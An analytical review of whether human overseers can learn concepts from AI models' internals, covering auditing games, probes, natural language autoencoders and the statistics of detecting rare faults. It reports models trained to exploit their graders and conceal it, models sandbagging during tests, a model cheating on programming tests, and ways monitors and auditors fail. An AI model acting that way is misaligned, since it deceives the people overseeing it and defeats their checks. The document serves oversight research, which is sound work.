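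The strongest reason for people to learn a new distinction is that a model uses a concept that has no name. Wulczyn and colleagues' program could measure the tumour adipose feature, and patients' records showed that it predicted survival. But people had to look at the patches to discover that they showed tumour cells next to fat. Otherwise, the researchers would have found it hard to rule out that the feature was an accident of how laboratories prepare slides, and nobody could have connected it with the German group's discovery. Only a few people had to do this. Once specialists have understood a concept and labelled enough examples, a program may be able to apply it for everyone else.

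### Human learning and the pace of new models

Teaching a few specialists is also more realistic because people learn slowly compared with how fast models change. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the logic puzzles, and its successor, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later, solved 60.5%. Chick sexers estimated that they needed 2.4 months to master a single distinction, and Go professionals' gains from AI built up over almost two years.

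The lesson on retinas took only 15 minutes, but a model can have a great many concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues' sparse autoencoders had 12,288 features each. At 15 minutes per feature, learning all of one autoencoder's features would take 3,072 hours, or about a year and a half of 40-hour weeks, not counting the practice needed to remember the early ones. People could learn only a small selection, which someone would have to choose. Preparing the lessons would also take time, since Delavari and colleagues had to test 14 possible differences to find five worth teaching. AI could speed up the preparation more easily than the learning.

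Some of what overseers learn from a model stays useful after the model is replaced. A sign of cancer, for example, is a fact about patients, so it stays useful whichever network revealed it. A concept that only describes how one model behaves may not apply to the next version. Developers would also have to retrain any new words, because the numbers that represent a word fit only one model. The word's meaning may still carry over. For example, "lack" also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Google made both models. Overseers with limited time should therefore prioritize distinctions about the world, and recheck what they have learned about a model whenever its developer replaces it.

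## Can overseers trust a distinction taught from the model they oversee?

To recheck a distinction, overseers need something to check it against. The chess and medical studies had AlphaZero's moves or patients' records, but overseers most need a model's help where no trusted labels exist. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that studying a network's internals is unlikely to help someone build a classifier if they have representative labelled data, but may help where such data is scarce or people can't judge the behaviour. Similarly, overseers with thousands of trusted labels could learn a distinction from those, but without them they can't easily tell whether a lesson drawn from the model was right.

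An overseer may learn a cue the model doesn't use, because the explanation is unfaithful. An overseer may also learn the wrong distinction from a faithful explanation, if the model's distinction isn't the one the overseer wants. For example, if the model has only learned which reports look honest, an overseer who learns the same distinction will still accept the dishonest reports that fool people.

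### Two classifiers that give the same answers

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Samuel Marks proposed a simplified version of this problem. Two classifiers give the same answer on every input a researcher has, but only one works as intended, so they would disagree on other inputs. The researcher has to work out which one it is by looking inside both. In one of Marks's examples, from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, one classifier sorts statements by whether they are true and the other by whether smart people believe them. The two agree on the available statements because people are right about all of them.

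Marks and his colleagues solved an easy case. They used the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to train a classifier to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%.

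The researchers showed that someone without the balanced set could have discovered this from the internals. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers. They read texts that activated each one and judged that 55 were about gender, including one for female pronouns. Switching off these 55 raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Then refitting the classifier's last step on the original, unbalanced data raised it to 93%, as good as training on balanced data.

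So people corrected a classifier without any labels for the cases that mattered. But they already knew the difference between gender and profession, and which of the two they wanted the classifier to use. Marks expects the method to fail completely at separating truth from what smart people believe, because the features for the two would be as hard to tell apart as the classifiers themselves. He is more hopeful when the bad classifier has to represent something suspicious that the good one can ignore. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, a classifier that judges only by what the video will show must depend on the cameras.

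A reader objected that the researchers had interpreted the features using general web text, which probably included male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the biographies alone would have been enough to identify a feature for female pronouns. The biographies couldn't have ruled out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considered that far-fetched. An overseer learning an unfamiliar concept is less able to judge which alternatives are far-fetched. The teaching examples should therefore come from a wider range of cases than the ones people can label, because otherwise they will leave the concept as ambiguous as the labels did.

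### What auditors have learned from internals

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in previous experiments with this game, tools for reading internals worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data behind it.

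The successful teams had learned a fact about one model. No published study seems to have tested these auditors on new outputs without their tools, so it is unknown whether they became better at recognising the fault by reading. An experimenter could mix outputs from the faulty model with outputs from a normal one, then test whether the auditors identify the faulty model's outputs better than a control group taught with labelled examples.

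Auditors did badly in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models. Two were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during tests. The other three were sound but could have harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are concept vectors used as detectors, in this case for deception. They missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three sound ones as sandbagging.

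The probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many of the tests, but they also responded to quirks of models that weren't sandbagging. Errors like these could introduce a wrong cue into a lesson. If a teacher had used the texts with the highest probe scores as prototypes of deception, some might have been honest texts full of double negatives. Trainees could easily have learned to spot the double negatives instead of deception, because those are much easier to see.

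In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Showing the sandbagging models one correct answer restored their full performance, but doing the same sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues point out that error rates from one team and so few models aren't reliable. The people who made the models were also trying to fool the auditors, which wouldn't be the case if a fault arose by accident.

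People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and let the agent make ten guesses about each model. The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting with the models. The most successful tool, which generated many varied prompts and didn't look at internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used internals helped with some models, but they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

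Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but couldn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person learning an unfamiliar concept could have the same difficulty, because the evidence helps only if they can think of what it might mean.

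### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, which could make them useful for teaching. Some answer questions about activations, such as the one that *LatentQA* introduces. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces a description without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, V, turns a list of activations, h, into a short text. The second copy, R, tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the difference:

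error = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

share of variation explained = 1 − error / (average of |h − average h|²)

Suppose there are only two lists of activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and R returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The error is 0.18 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5, so the share explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The NLAs in the paper reached shares between 0.6 and 0.8.

A text can score well even if some of its statements are false, because the score only measures how well R can rebuild the activations from it. Both copies were first trained on guesses by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, about what a language model would be processing at a given point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It probably also makes the descriptions sound plausible even when they are wrong.

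NLA descriptions are often wrong about details. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. An overseer can check these statements against the text but can't directly check statements about what the model was planning, which are the kind an overseer would most want to learn from.

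The descriptions can still be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the NLA's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. NLAs also helped AI auditors investigate the model that exploited its graders. Auditors without access to the training data still usually missed the hidden motive, but Anthropic reports that those with an NLA found it 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools.

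*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on faults that nobody had planted. For example, Google's model Gemma misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error. The researchers collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which were true. Opus could read the conversation and, in some conditions, also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that answers questions about activations.

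None of the tools helped Opus, changing the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting the researchers tried. The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the feature to be edited and the behaviour, but included an explicit causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A learner can know that the model represented the names "max" and "min" without knowing that these names caused the mistake. People might gain more from the tools than Opus did, since Opus could already work out a lot from the conversation, but nobody has shown that they do.

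Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Anthropic has already built monitors for its working systems around tools that turn activations into text, but its researchers don't yet trust them as the main safeguard. A monitor that is often wrong can still be useful because other checks can catch its mistakes. If an overseer learns a mistaken distinction, the error is harder to contain because the overseer will repeat it in later judgements.

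### When the fault is rare

Even a correct lesson may be of little use if the fault is rare. Suppose overseers learn to recognise a fault as well as people learned to tell men's retinas from women's, with a paired-choice score of 66% (a d′ of about 0.58). An unbiased overseer judging one output at a time would then flag 61.5% of faulty outputs and 38.5% of sound ones.

If 1% of outputs are faulty, 10,000 outputs will contain 100 faulty ones and 9,900 sound ones. The overseer will flag about 61 of the faulty outputs and 3,814 of the sound ones:

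share of alarms that are right = 61 / (61 + 3,814) ≈ 1.6%

This is only slightly better than picking outputs at random, which would find a fault 1% of the time. If the overseer were stricter and flagged only 1% of sound outputs, about 4% of the flagged outputs would be faulty, but the overseer would miss 96% of the faults.

Several overseers could rate each output and average their ratings. If n overseers have the same d′ and their errors have a correlation of r, the combined sensitivity is:

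combined d′ = d′ · √(n / (1 + (n − 1) · r))

With 25 overseers and independent errors, d′ is five times as high as with one overseer. The table shows the results for the same 10,000 outputs when the errors are correlated.

| Correlation between overseers' errors | Combined d′ | Faults flagged (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 93 | 717 | 11.5% |
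| 0.2 | 1.21 | 73 | 2,697 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 66 | 3,395 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 61 | 3,814 | 1.6% |

If the errors are independent, the group could also set a stricter threshold. If it flagged only 1% of sound outputs, it would still catch 72% of the faults, and 42% of the outputs it flagged would be faulty. But overseers who had the same lesson are unlikely to make independent errors. If the lesson taught them to look for double negatives, all 25 will flag the same honest texts, and their agreement will make the mistake look like a reliable finding.

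A developer could still use weak overseers to decide which outputs should get a more resource-intensive check. In this example, one unbiased overseer would reduce the number to check from 10,000 to about 3,900, but would miss 39 of the 100 faults.

### Checks that could justify trust

Developers can test overseers on planted faults, because the developers then know the right answers. The test should also include sound outputs with harmless oddities, as Taylor and colleagues' game did, and it needs many of them. An overseer who raises no false alarms on 100 sound outputs could still raise them on about 3% of sound outputs in the long run. At that rate, with faults in 1% of outputs, only about a quarter of the overseer's alarms would be right, even if the overseer caught every fault.

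Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, though. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training on a fault makes concepts unrelated to the conversation show up in the activations, which makes the fault easier to find. Natural faults are often caused by something in the conversation. Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, and Taylor and colleagues think this may be true of their sandbagging models. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the fault was planted, ranging from 51% with the easiest kind of model to 22% with the hardest. Overseers should therefore face several kinds of planted fault, including some made by people who had no part in designing the lesson.

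For natural faults, overseers can test the distinction by using it to make predictions about fresh data, as Delavari and colleagues did with the retina before they taught anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is convincing only if it rests at least partly on behaviour. Suppose a lesson is meant to help overseers recognise code in which the model took a shortcut. They could rate how suspicious new programs look, and the developer could then run tests that neither the model nor the overseers had seen. If the programs they rated as suspicious fail no more often than the others, the lesson was probably wrong, or they didn't learn it.

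Some concepts, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test, have no such outcome to predict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should raise or lower the measurement. For example, they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the NLA's descriptions then mentioned testing less often, or at least no more often, in all 11 sets of prompts. This is evidence that the measurement moves in the right direction, but not that its exact level is right. In one scenario, where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA method detected suspicion of a test less often than the model expressed it in writing.

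A prediction based on a concept can come true even if the concept only accompanies the real cause. To find out whether the model uses the concept, researchers can change it inside the network, as Marks and colleagues did when they switched off the gender features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this after an NLA's description suggested that Claude planned to end a line of rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

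An intervention like this tests the explanation but not whether overseers have learned the concept from it. To test both, a researcher could strengthen or weaken the concept in the model and ask overseers to rate the outputs without knowing which were which. If their ratings didn't follow the change, they would have learned something other than the model's concept. If the ratings did follow it, the concept could still be the wrong one to look for, since overseers who had accurately learned the model's concept of what looks honest, rather than what is honest, would also pass. To detect that error, researchers would need to check the ratings against deliberately planted faults or later outcomes.

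Researchers can also check whether different methods of explanation agree. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a calculation tool returned 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. This was supported by a separate method that estimates how much each feature contributes to the output. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as early work, could provide another check. It reads out a model's concepts with one linear calculation per layer, so it can't make up a story as a language model can, though it may be wrong in other ways.

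Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when both could have reached the answer by guessing. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the behaviours in the NLA paper to older Claude models without mentioning the causes. For each behaviour, a model's first three guesses included the NLA's explanation at least 60% of the time. To check for guessing, a researcher could run the same tool on a model that behaves similarly for a different, known reason. If the tool gives the same explanation for both models, the explanation probably comes from the behaviour rather than the activations.

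Developers could also teach overseers by different methods, which would make shared errors less likely. Suppose the 25 overseers learn in five groups of five, each from a different kind of explanation. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a group and none between groups, 3.9% of the alarms would be right, compared with 1.9% if all 25 had the same lesson. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because explanations drawn from one model can share that model's mistakes. Developers could teach one group only from labelled examples, even if those covered only the easier cases, so that at least one set of judgements didn't depend on the model's explanations.
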